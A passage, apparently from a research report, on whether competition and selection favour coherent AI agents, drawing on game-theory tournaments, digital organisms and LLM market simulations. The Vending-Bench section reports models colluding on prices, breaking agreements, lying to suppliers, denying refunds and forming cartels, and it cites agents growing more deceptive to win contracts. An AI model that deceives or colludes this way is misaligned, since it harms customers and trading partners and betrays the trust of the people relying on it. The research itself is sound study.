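Better evidence would cover these decisions as well as the amount of automated work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how far automation has gone and whether human oversight is keeping up. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that, for now, nearly all the evidence comes from what companies choose to publish.

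## Tournaments of programs and digital organisms

Companies publish little about how they choose between AI systems, but in a simulation a researcher can record every competitor, contest and copy. Since about 1980, researchers have staged contests between simple programs, and in some of them the winners multiplied. These contests let us check whether programs that plan ahead beat programs that don't.

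### Tit-for-tat and its rivals

The best-known contests used the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always scores more than cooperating in a single round, but two players who always defect score only a third as much as two players who always cooperate.

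The political scientist Robert Axelrod asked game theorists to submit programs that would play this game. *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1987) describes the first tournament, in which 14 entries and a program that chose at random all played one another. The winner was the simplest entry, tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that tit-for-tat also won a second tournament, whose 62 entrants knew the results of the first and could design their programs accordingly.

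Tit-for-tat responds to the same moves in the same way on every run, but it doesn't predict anything or compare outcomes. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it won overall by scoring well against many different opponents.

One entry in the first tournament did plan. Downing, named after its author, estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate after Downing cooperated and after it defected, then chose whatever would maximize its long-run score. But it started by assuming that opponents wouldn't respond to its behavior, so it defected on its first two moves. Many opponents punished it, and it came tenth. With a more optimistic starting assumption, it would have won easily.

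Two people submitted a revised Downing to the second tournament, and both versions finished in the bottom half. One of their problems was a program called Tester, which defected on its first move. If the opponent ever retaliated, Tester cooperated and played tit-for-tat from then on. Otherwise it went on to defect on alternate moves. Because Tester cooperated a little more than half the time, Downing calculated that it should keep cooperating. It would have done better to retaliate once, but its model of opponents didn't allow for one that becomes more cooperative after being punished.

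Downing pursued its goal consistently but lost because its beliefs were mistaken. This fits Blume and Easley's finding that accurate beliefs help traders survive, and it shows that coherence doesn't help much if an agent badly misjudges its rivals.

### When the winners multiply

A tournament only ranks its entrants. To see what selection would do, Axelrod replayed the second tournament as an ecological simulation, in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank in proportion to its average score. A simplified example with three strategies shows how this works. Pushovers always cooperate, exploiters always defect, and reciprocators play tit-for-tat. Ignoring the first move of each match, the shares change as follows:

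| Rounds of selection | Pushovers | Exploiters | Reciprocators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 33% | 48% | 19% |
| 8 | 9% | 66% | 24% |
| 12 | 4% | 38% | 58% |
| 16 | 5% | 3% | 93% |

Exploiters do best at first, but they depend on easily exploited programs, which soon become scarce. Reciprocators then take over because they do well with one another. A program called Harrington, which placed eighth in the actual tournament, followed a similar pattern in Axelrod's replay, growing at first and then declining as the weaker programs it exploited disappeared.

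The same could happen to an AI agent that makes its money by exploiting incoherent rivals. As it drives them out, its ability to exploit them becomes less valuable. A few incoherent agents might then survive, like the last pushovers in the table, because no one is left to exploit them, though they would still lose whatever they waste on their own.

Axelrod also let new strategies evolve. He wrote each strategy as a string of 70 letters that specified what to do after every combination of the last three moves. The most successful strategies produced offspring by mixing their strings, with occasional mutations. After 50 generations of competing against eight programs that represented the second tournament, the typical evolved strategy did about as well as tit-for-tat and usually behaved like it.

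In 11 of the 40 runs, the typical strategy did substantially better than tit-for-tat. These strategies defected on the first move, used the response to work out which opponent they faced, and exploited the one that could be exploited. They were more like planners than tit-for-tat, since they gave up some points early to get useful information. But the eight opponents never changed, and Axelrod pointed out that in an ecological simulation such strategies would undermine their own success, because the opponent they exploited would become rarer.

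### How the winner depends on the other entrants

Tit-for-tat owed part of its success to luck and to the other entrants. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the original programs 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the tournaments, and a program by Otto Borufsen won another 31 percent. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of cycles of retaliation and checks every 25 moves whether its opponent seems random or hostile.

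Such cycles are tit-for-tat's main weakness. In Axelrod's first tournament, it faced Joss, which played the same way except that it defected unprovoked about 10 percent of the time. After two unprovoked defections, both programs defected on every move. They finished 200 moves with 236 and 241 points, when steady cooperation would have given each of them 600. Accidents have the same effect. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1 percent chance of being reversed, tit-for-tat finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth.

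A player can avoid these cycles by forgiving some defections at random. Knight and colleagues added strategies from a later tournament to Axelrod's field, and two that forgive at random finished above tit-for-tat, one of them only narrowly. These strategies can respond differently to the same history, so they are less consistent from run to run than tit-for-tat. Competition can therefore favor randomness over consistency when rigid behavior keeps an agent in a low-scoring pattern.

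Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament with 272 strategies, in which the best of the original programs, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. Automated search had produced 11 of the top 15. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* summarizes an earlier study of 195 strategies, which similarly found that winners were clever, adaptable and slightly envious. The simplicity that won Axelrod's tournaments did not reliably lead to success in others.

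### Markets that work without clever traders

In 1990 and 1991, the Santa Fe Institute held a tournament for programs that traded in a double auction, where buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices. *Characterizing effective trading strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994) compared the 30 entries and found that a simple rule of thumb did much better than programs that used statistics to predict prices or explicitly optimized their decisions.

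The winning program, written by the economist Todd Kaplan, mostly waited. It let the others bid until the highest bid and the lowest asking price were close together, then took the deal. Its rivals' bidding had already found a reasonable price, so it didn't need a way to estimate one itself.

Kaplan's strategy of waiting to take other traders' offers fails if every trader uses it, because there are then no offers to take. In later simulations, how quickly prices settled and how much traders gained in total depended on how many of them used the strategy. His program's success therefore doesn't show that a market made up of such programs would work.

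In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random offers. They measured allocative efficiency, the share of all possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. For example, if a buyer values a bag of coffee at $10 and it costs a seller $6, a trade between them creates a gain of $4. Efficiency came close to 100 percent as long as the programs couldn't buy for more than an item was worth to them or sell for less than it cost. Miller, Palmer and Rust report nearly the same efficiency for the mixture of programs in the Santa Fe tournament, many of which were far more sophisticated.

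Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency came mostly from the market's structure rather than the traders' intelligence. Critics reply that the ban on loss-making trades is a restriction on the traders, not a feature of the market. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces the result but finds that it depends on a previously unnoticed detail of the market's rules. *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* finds that smart agents don't necessarily improve a market and that restricting them can make it more efficient.

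So an efficient market is poor evidence that the agents in it are coherent. However, Gode and Sunder's random traders didn't have to survive selection. Efficiency measures the traders' total gain, not how it is divided, and under selection a clever program among random ones could take a larger share and multiply. The ban on loss-making trades would limit how much it could take.

### Copying beats discovery

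Winners did multiply in a tournament that Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) describe in *Why Copy Others?*. They offered a €10,000 prize for the best strategy for learning in a changing world and received 104 entries. The world offered 100 possible behaviors, a few of which paid much more than the rest, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In each round, an agent could do one of three things:

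- Innovate: learn the exact payoff of a randomly chosen behavior it didn't know.
- Observe: copy a behavior that another agent was using, with some risk of error.
- Exploit: use a behavior it already knew and collect the payoff.

Each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying every round. When one died, another agent's offspring replaced it, and agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to reproduce. A strategy's score was its average share of the population late in the simulation.

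The best strategies hardly innovated, although most theories had predicted that a mixture of innovating and copying would win. The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by copying. When Rendell and colleagues changed it to learn only by innovating, it came last among the ten finalists.

In the first stage, 53 percent of copying attempts taught the agent nothing new. Copying was still worthwhile because agents tended to use the best behavior they knew, so copiers saw behaviors already selected for high payoffs. If a random behavior has an average payoff of 1, then in this tournament's distribution of payoffs, the better of two random behaviors averages 1.5 and the best of five averages about 2.3.

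Copying sounds like a victory for simplicity, but deciding when to copy took some calculation. Discountmachine and the runner-up both estimated what a remembered behavior was still worth:

expected payoff = *w*(1 − *p*)^*i* + *m*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*i*)

Here *w* is the payoff the agent remembers from *i* rounds ago, *p* is the estimated chance per round that the payoff has changed, and *m* is the average payoff of all behaviors. If an agent remembers a payoff of 10 from five rounds ago, the average is 2 and *p* is 0.1, the behavior's expected payoff is now about 6.7. Discountmachine was also the only finalist to weigh the future benefits of learning more against those of using what it already knew. Of all the winners so far, it came closest to a planner that maximizes expected payoff.

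Selection can spread a strategy that leaves everyone worse off. The strategies that did best in the tournament had the lowest average payoffs when everyone used them. Agents that only copy others depend on innovators for new behaviors, and without innovators they discover new behaviors only through copying errors.

### Programs that evolve

Most of these tournaments could only select among strategies that people had written. Digital organisms are programs that copy themselves with occasional errors, so they can evolve in ways their creators didn't expect.

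The ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, an early example of digital organisms, around 1990. He started with one program of 80 instructions that could copy itself, and its descendants competed for memory and processing time. Soon some programs of about 45 instructions had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbor's instead. Selection favored these parasites, even though they could no longer reproduce by themselves, because a shorter program takes less time to copy. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and others evolved ways to exploit the parasites.

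Another system, Avida, shows that selection can also build complex abilities. In 2003, the biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues reported giving its programs extra processing time as a reward for carrying out logical operations. The hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only the hardest one. A complex ability can thus fail to evolve if the steps toward it go unrewarded, even when the ability itself would be rewarded. This may be less of an obstacle for AI developers, who can aim directly for an ability they expect customers to want.

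Unlike the Avida team, which chose the operations to reward, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) set no goal in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. They filled a simulated world with up to 60,000 agents, each controlled by a small neural network. Agents needed water, energy and a material called biomass to survive and reproduce, and each child inherited a slightly altered copy of its parent's network. Agents changed only through mutation because "there's no learning signal," as Aaron Walsman, who led the study, explains in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026).

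In one experiment, agents lived in the sea beside a beach. Those that wandered onto land often couldn't find their way back and died there, which removed biomass from the water and slowly starved the rest of the population. Some agents had a compass, and their descendants evolved the ability to travel inland, collect the biomass and return to the water.

In worlds at least 256 cells wide, this behavior evolved in all 12 runs with a compass, and no population died out. Without a compass, it evolved in one of 12 runs, and eight populations died out. In the smallest worlds, 64 cells wide, three of four populations died out even with a compass. Walsman says that a larger population is less likely to be wiped out early by something harmful, which fits the earlier formulas for luck in small populations.

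These agents' networks had no memory, so each action depended only on what the agent sensed at that moment, including how much water and food it carried, and on chance. A rule such as "head west when water runs low" could produce a long journey that looked planned even though the agent had no plan.

The agents' performance on other maps suggests that they relied on simple rules like this. Agents with a compass survived in all eight runs on an island or a narrow strip of land between two seas, but died out in two of four runs around a lake and one of four around a channel. Bejjani and colleagues suspect this is because walking straight east or west always leads back to water on the island and the strip, while no rule that easy works around the lake or channel. The agents persisted through many steps, as a long task requires, but they may not have been able to adjust if the coastline had changed.

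This simulation could also directly test whether selection favors run-to-run consistency. Each agent's choices are partly random, and its children inherit the amount of randomness, with mutations. A researcher could therefore track whether the randomness shrinks over generations, and whether it shrinks faster in some environments than others.

### What a capable planner could gain

Planning helped little in some of these contests. In Knight and colleagues' rerun of Axelrod's tournament, the programs in first and fifteenth place differed by less than 5 percent in average score. Every round posed the same choice, so a program that remembered only one move missed little. Planning helps more in tasks such as organizing a delivery, where early mistakes cause problems much later and each step depends on how the last one went.

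How much competition favors planning also depends on the penalty for computation. Axelrod didn't penalize programs for computation, so Downing's calculations didn't lower its score. In Tierra, programs competed for processing time, and extra instructions were a disadvantage. AI agents are in between, since their owners pay for every step but may earn far more from a finished job than the computation costs.

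Planning can also happen before the contest. The winner of the 272-strategy tournament looked up each move in a table based on a few past moves, but a computer had searched through many candidates to find that table. A company could likewise test thousands of sets of instructions for a purchasing agent and sell the best one. Competition would then reward the company's planning, even if the agent itself followed fixed rules.

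The success of simple strategies also doesn't show that a capable planner would lose to them. A planner that found tit-for-tat worked best against its rivals could play it, then change strategy when they did. Downing couldn't do this because its author had fixed its theory of how opponents behave. A fairer test would need competitors that can revise such theories as they play, which language models can at least attempt.

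## Competitions between language-model agents

Language models have already played in tournaments like Axelrod's. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from OpenAI and Google in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma against ten fixed programs, including tit-for-tat and one that moved at random. Each main tournament began with two copies of all 12 entrants. The prompt told the models to maximize their total score and gave the chance that a match would end after each round. Over five phases, entrants multiplied by this rule, with the result rounded to a whole number:

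new copies = old copies × (entrant's score per move / average score per move)²

Copies were exact, so selection could make a strategy more common but couldn't produce a new one.

Each match had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, so most lasted a single move and selection was severe. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated on 96 percent of its moves and died out one phase before the random program did. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 2 percent. By the last phase, the population consisted of only 16 copies of Gemini and eight of a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting. These survivors defect against each other on nearly every move, so selection left the whole population with low scores.

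When the chance of ending was 25 percent, the same 12 entrants, including the random one, kept two copies each through all five phases. This was partly because of rounding. An entrant that scored 10 percent above average earned 2.42 copies, which was rounded down to two. An entrant normally had to score about 12 percent above average to gain a copy, or 13 percent below to lose one, so a smaller advantage did not change the number of copies.

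GPT-4o mini cooperated on 87 to 96 percent of moves whether matches were long or short. Gemini's cooperation dropped from 85 percent in the longest matches to 2 percent in the shortest, which is closer to goal-directed behavior. But the suspicious version of tit-for-tat, which follows a fixed rule, also survived the harsh tournament, so selection there favored defection regardless of how an entrant arrived at it.

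The most calculating entrant was an ordinary program called Bayesian. Like Downing in Axelrod's first tournament, it estimated what kind of opponent it faced and chose the best response. When matches were long and the newer models took part, it grew from two copies to seven, the largest increase of any entrant. In the 75 percent tournament it died out, probably because matches ended before it had learned anything. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these tournaments only once, so luck may explain some of the differences.

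### Passing on written strategies

An earlier experiment let strategies change as they spread. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which one agent gives up some of its resources and its partner receives twice as much. Partners never met again, but donors could see how generous the recipient had recently been to others. After 12 rounds, the poorer half dropped out, and their replacements read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model was tested in five runs.

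Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative in three of their five runs. GPT-4o agents ended up slightly poorer in all five, and several Gemini 1.5 Flash runs improved and then collapsed. Selection was equally strong in every run, since half the agents always lost their place, but the runs differed in model and starting point. The three successful Claude runs began with average donations of 50 to 54 percent, and the two unsuccessful ones began with 44 and 47 percent.

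Selection may not have caused the improvement. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so cooperation could have risen through rewriting alone. Such an increase would belong in the redesign term of the Price equation. Vallinder and Hughes say they would need a further experiment to rule out this explanation.

The strategies grew more elaborate but not tidier. Vallinder and Hughes present one as typical of Claude's tenth generation, and it contains more than a dozen numbers. It raises donations in the final 14 percent of rounds, but this rule has no effect because agents never know how many rounds there will be. It also shifts donations at random by up to two percentage points, which makes the agent slightly less consistent from run to run. Removing half the population every generation had not eliminated either feature, presumably because neither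 did much harm.

### Programs that fight over memory

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT and the company Sakana AI, pitted programs written by a language model against one another in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote existing programs, and a new version replaced an old one only if it scored higher and behaved similarly, measured by how much memory it used and how many processes it started. Each round's champion had to do well against earlier champions, all fighting at once.

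Programs that evolved against a single opponent beat or tied only 28 percent of human-written programs on average. Those that faced a growing list of rivals did better against a wide range of opponents, and one beat or tied about 85 percent of the human-written programs. Across 96 runs with different starting programs, the champions also came to perform more alike, while their code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs.

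This is some evidence that competition pushes different lineages toward similar behavior, but not that the behavior was coherent in any sense relevant here. The best programs tended to start many processes, which makes them hard to kill but requires no plan. The experiment also can't show whether competition destroys variety within a population, because the replacement rule was designed to preserve variety. When Kumar and colleagues removed that protection, the later champions got worse.

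Some champions formed loops in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. There were 77 percent fewer loops when each champion faced the full history of rivals than when it had to beat only the one before it. A company that always switched to whatever beat its current program could go around such a loop forever, paying for every switch. This would make the company a money pump even if each program in the loop had perfectly coherent preferences.

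### A market whose rules the agents never learn

Unlike the agents in the two game experiments, those in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) didn't know they were supposed to maximize a score. The researchers gave 20 agents one hard arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. They had no memory, received no feedback, and didn't know how they were paid or that they could go bankrupt.

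Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined it 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each token (roughly a word or part of a word) that the agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude wrote a variation on the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, and a new agent started with the variation. At the start, the average agent in either market lost a little over 200 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds.

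| | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Random removal, no payments | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The figures are averages over ten runs. In the market that charged for tokens, prompts evolved toward phrases such as "Silence is mandatory". This selection for brevity also reduced accuracy, even though nothing in the market rewarded wrong answers, because agents that write out their working get more answers right.

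Removing agents at random (bottom row) left fewer than seven of the 20 founding lineages, so a loss of variety is not enough to show selection. Accuracy also rose under random removal, even though it wasn't rewarded. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that Claude's rewriting alone made prompts more careful. Rewriting could account for up to half of the accuracy gain in the market with fines, although accuracy there still ended significantly higher than under random removal.

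Coherence can spread or disappear as a side effect of selection for other traits. Checking a new decision against earlier ones takes tokens, which cost money, so customers who care mostly about price could select against that checking without ever noticing an incoherent choice. A simple consistency score might not reveal the loss of coherence. On a measure like that of Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that always fails gets a perfect score, and an agent that is right 10 percent of the time would look more consistent than one that is right 37 percent of the time.

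### Vending machines on the same street

Andon Labs, the company behind the vending-machine simulation, also runs Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several models operate machines at one location and can email each other. The agents don't reproduce, so the Arena shows only which behavior is profitable against a particular set of rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest balance after a simulated year, averaging $11,182, in a contest with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. This average doesn't show how consistent the runs were, since it could come from steady results or from a mix of large profits and near-bankruptcies.

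The three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to Reece (2026), who summarizes a TechCrunch article, Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. If customers always pick the cheapest machine, this costs Sol one cent a bottle and triples its sales. Sol broke its word, but its choices fit a single ranking in which more profit is better. Such deception is compatible with preference coherence and may even be a sign of it.

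Dishonesty didn't win Sol the contest, though, and other Arena results also leave it unclear whether dishonesty helps agents win. In April, Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Its source was Sam Altman, who has an interest in the result because he runs OpenAI. But Distill Intelligence, summarizing Andon Labs' tests, also says that misconduct didn't lead to better outcomes.

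Later models still misbehaved. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. The model also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies. Carrying out such a plan takes persistence, but the model already had that ability, and the competition only gave it a use for it.

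The same tactics could fare differently under selection. If customers copied Sol because it made money, more and more machines would belong to agents that propose a minimum price and then undercut it. Those agents would soon have reason to ignore one another's proposals, and the trick would stop working, as Kaplan's waiting strategy did when every trader used it. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions and became more deceptive, which won them more contracts. This is a step closer to evolution, but the agents changed individually, and none replaced another.

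The single-player version reveals more about why agents lose money. Epoch AI explains that Vending-Bench 2 adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. It also reports that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year. Futurism reports averages of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* says that the top models kept using their tools properly throughout, whereas GPT-5.1 lost money by trusting suppliers too much.

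The better models seem to lose more through poor strategy than through the kind of breakdown that led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to contact the FBI. This reading is tentative because, according to *AutoVend*, it is hard to tell from final results alone why an agent succeeds or fails. An agent that keeps overpaying may be a bad negotiator, or it may have forgotten a cheaper offer from the previous month.

### Trading contests

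Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company nof1, gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency on real markets. The first season ran from October 18 to November 3, 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives these final balances:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
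| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

An agent that never traded would have come third. The models also barely competed with one another. Accounts of this size hardly move the market, so each model could have made or lost nearly the same amount if the other five had not traded.

The losses seem to have come more from poor trading than from the agents losing track of the task. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that all six models were given the same prompts, and that Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini were the most inclined to bet on falling prices. According to *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain*, GPT-5 and Gemini also frequently reversed their positions.

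Reversals resemble a money pump. At a fee of 0.1 percent each, 100 reversals would cost a trader almost a tenth of its account. But a trader with perfectly coherent preferences will also reverse its position if its forecast changes, and bad forecasts can change often. To tell incoherent preferences from changing forecasts, researchers would have to give the same model the same market data several times and see whether it made the same trades.

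The next season's results suggest that luck played a large part in the first season's ranking. Aigazine reports Grok 4.20 in first place, with Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, the two winners of the first season, at about $5,950 each. Aigazine isn't a strong source, and two of its articles give different balances for Grok, but such a reversal would be unsurprising after a two-week contest. nof1 warned that the first season had no statistical controls and that short-term returns might reflect randomness. A customer who kept only the top two models would have been selecting mostly for luck.

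### What these designs can detect

The four evolutionary experiments differ in what they let agents inherit and in how they removed the losers.

| Experiment | What successors inherited | What lost its place | What happened to variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | The same model and prompt, unchanged | Entrants that scored well below average | From 12 strategies to two in the harshest tournament; no change in the mildest |
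| Vallinder and Hughes | Survivors' written advice | The poorer half of each generation | Strategies grew more complex, and runs of one model ended far apart |
| Kumar and colleagues | Program code, rewritten | Any program that a similar one outscored | Behavior became slightly more alike across runs; code did not |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | A rewritten prompt | Bankrupt agents, about 4 to 10 percent per round | Usually a single lineage survived when tokens cost money |

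The experiments with agents lasted only 5 to 25 rounds. In the two-type model, an advantage of 0.01 would raise the share of coherent agents from 50 percent to 51 percent after five rounds and 56 percent after 25. In populations of 12 to 24 agents, random variation would hide changes of that size, so these experiments could detect only strong selection.

The agents in these experiments also inherited text instead of weights (trained parameters). A new prompt can tell an agent to work step by step, but it may not remove a circular preference left by training. Developers can retrain a model, so real competition can select on weights as well as prompts. But customers often edit only the prompts, and the experiments are fairly realistic for them.

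A more basic problem is that most of these contests gave the agents a goal. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models to maximize their scores, and Vallinder and Hughes also told them that the best-performing half would survive. Such contests can show whether agents that pursue a goal well do better, but not whether competition would give a goal to agents without one. Pilgrim and colleagues avoided this problem, but their agents had no memory and answered single questions, so they had little chance to pursue anything.

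### A direct test

An experiment could test the conjecture directly by combining Pilgrim and colleagues' market with a longer job, such as buying an office's coffee for a simulated month. Agents would differ in their prompts and saved notes, and their successors would inherit both with variations. The experimenter would not tell the agents, or the model that rewrites their prompts, what the market rewards. Customers would renew agents based on profit.

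Between rounds, the experimenter would test copies of the agents separately, and the results would have no effect on survival:

- For preference coherence, offer each agent pairs of suppliers and look for circular choices.
- For run-to-run consistency, give it the same week several times.
- For long-task persistence, see whether it finishes orders that take many steps.
- For goal-directed behavior, close its usual supplier without warning and see whether the coffee still arrives.

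Several markets would run side by side. One would remove agents at random, at the same rate as the others, to measure how much prompts change through rewriting alone. In another, dealers would look for agents with circular preferences and offer them trades. A third would have many dealers, to check whether competition among them protects these agents, as Laibson and Yariv's theorem suggests. The experimenter could also vary the price of tokens, and vary buffering by giving agents more starting money.

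To measure selection strength, half the agents in some runs would start with a known fault, such as a rule that makes their preferences circular. If customers renewed or replaced every agent in each round, a population of 1,000 would be enough to detect a small effect. With *s* at 0.01, the share of agents without the fault would rise from 50 to about 56 percent in 25 rounds, while chance would typically shift the average of 20 runs by less than two points. Those 20 runs would take 500,000 agent-months for each market. Pilgrim and colleagues needed only 15,000 single answers for their whole study, so cost is the most likely reason to look only for larger effects.

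The conjecture would gain support if circular choices became rarer in the profit-driven markets than under random removal, and if agents that didn't make them earned more as a result. If agents became more persistent but circular choices stayed common, competition would be producing reliable agents whose preferences still conflict. If coherence rose only where tokens were cheap, it would depend on the price of computation as much as on competition. The experimenter could then repeat the test with models retrained on the survivors' work, so that successors inherited weights as well as instructions.

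## Measurements of coherence in trained models

Developers have released many increasingly capable models since 2023, so researchers can check whether coherence has risen with capability. The results differ between run-to-run consistency, preference coherence and persistence on long tasks.

### Whether mistakes repeat or scatter

To study run-to-run consistency, Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. They started from a standard formula:

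error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Suppose an office needs 10 kilos of coffee, and an order's error is the square of its distance from 10. In the table, an agent with two possible orders picks them equally often.

| Kilos ordered | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
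|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 8 or 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 11 or 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 10 or 11 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |

The agent that orders 10 or 11 kilos is more accurate and more consistent than the one that orders 11 or 13. But its error-incoherence is higher, because its bias is smaller by a larger factor than its scatter is. So a rise in error-incoherence doesn't mean a model has become less consistent.

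Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The models answered science and general-knowledge questions, fixed bugs in real software, and answered safety questions, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. Each model usually attempted each task at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, the calculation uses the probability of each answer.

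In every test, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and somewhat higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In another experiment, small models were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. But the largest had about 5 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest Qwen3 model in the study.

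### Objections to the measure

An earlier abstract by Hägele and colleagues called the measure "incoherence". The blog post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objected that, by this definition, a broken model that always gives the same output would count as extremely coherent. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and Hägele and colleagues explain in a blog post that they mainly care what errors look like, not how often they occur.

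This answers the objection to the name, but it also makes the finding less relevant to competition. Customers mostly want fewer mistakes. If they can repeat a task cheaply, they may even prefer mistakes that vary between attempts to consistent ones, because a second attempt might succeed. Developers may therefore face little pressure to lower error-incoherence, even if they face a lot of pressure to lower total error.

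Another objection is that models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out by splitting each model's answers to the same question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

This controls for how hard a question is overall, but some questions might allow one plausible short argument and several plausible long ones, so long answers to them would vary more whichever model was reasoning. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which also makes it doubtful that length itself is the cause. A long answer may instead be a sign that the model was unsure.

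Hägele and colleagues report that both bias and variance fall as models grow. The study's clearest implication for the conjecture is that larger models have become more consistent in absolute terms, but variance still makes up much of the remaining error, especially on long tasks.

### The survey behind the study

The study grew out of a survey by one of its authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He had one group of scientists rank 60 living creatures, people, organizations and machine learning models by intelligence. Another group ranked the same list by how well a single, consistent set of goals explained each one's behavior. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

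Only five people in the survey ranked intelligence and six ranked coherence, and those six often disagreed with each other. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested another explanation for the result, that a crow may only look less coherent than a sea anemone because people understand fewer of its actions. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls it unserious to present the survey as a separate line of evidence.

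The scientists in the survey also ranked living creatures as far more coherent than machine learning models of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might be the reason, since greater intelligence lasts in a species only if it helps individuals survive and reproduce. He proposed checking whether long-lived institutions are more coherent than equally intelligent ones that didn't last as long. This would be a useful test of his conjecture, although his comparison between animals and software is hard to interpret.

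He also pointed out that a system's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 100 that applies half of it coherently gets more done than one with a capability of 40 that applies 90 percent. Competition could therefore favor a less coherent system if it is capable enough to make up for the waste.

### Fitting a model's choices to a ranking

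The main evidence that models' preferences have become more coherent comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeated each question with the options in both orders to estimate how often a model preferred one outcome to the other.

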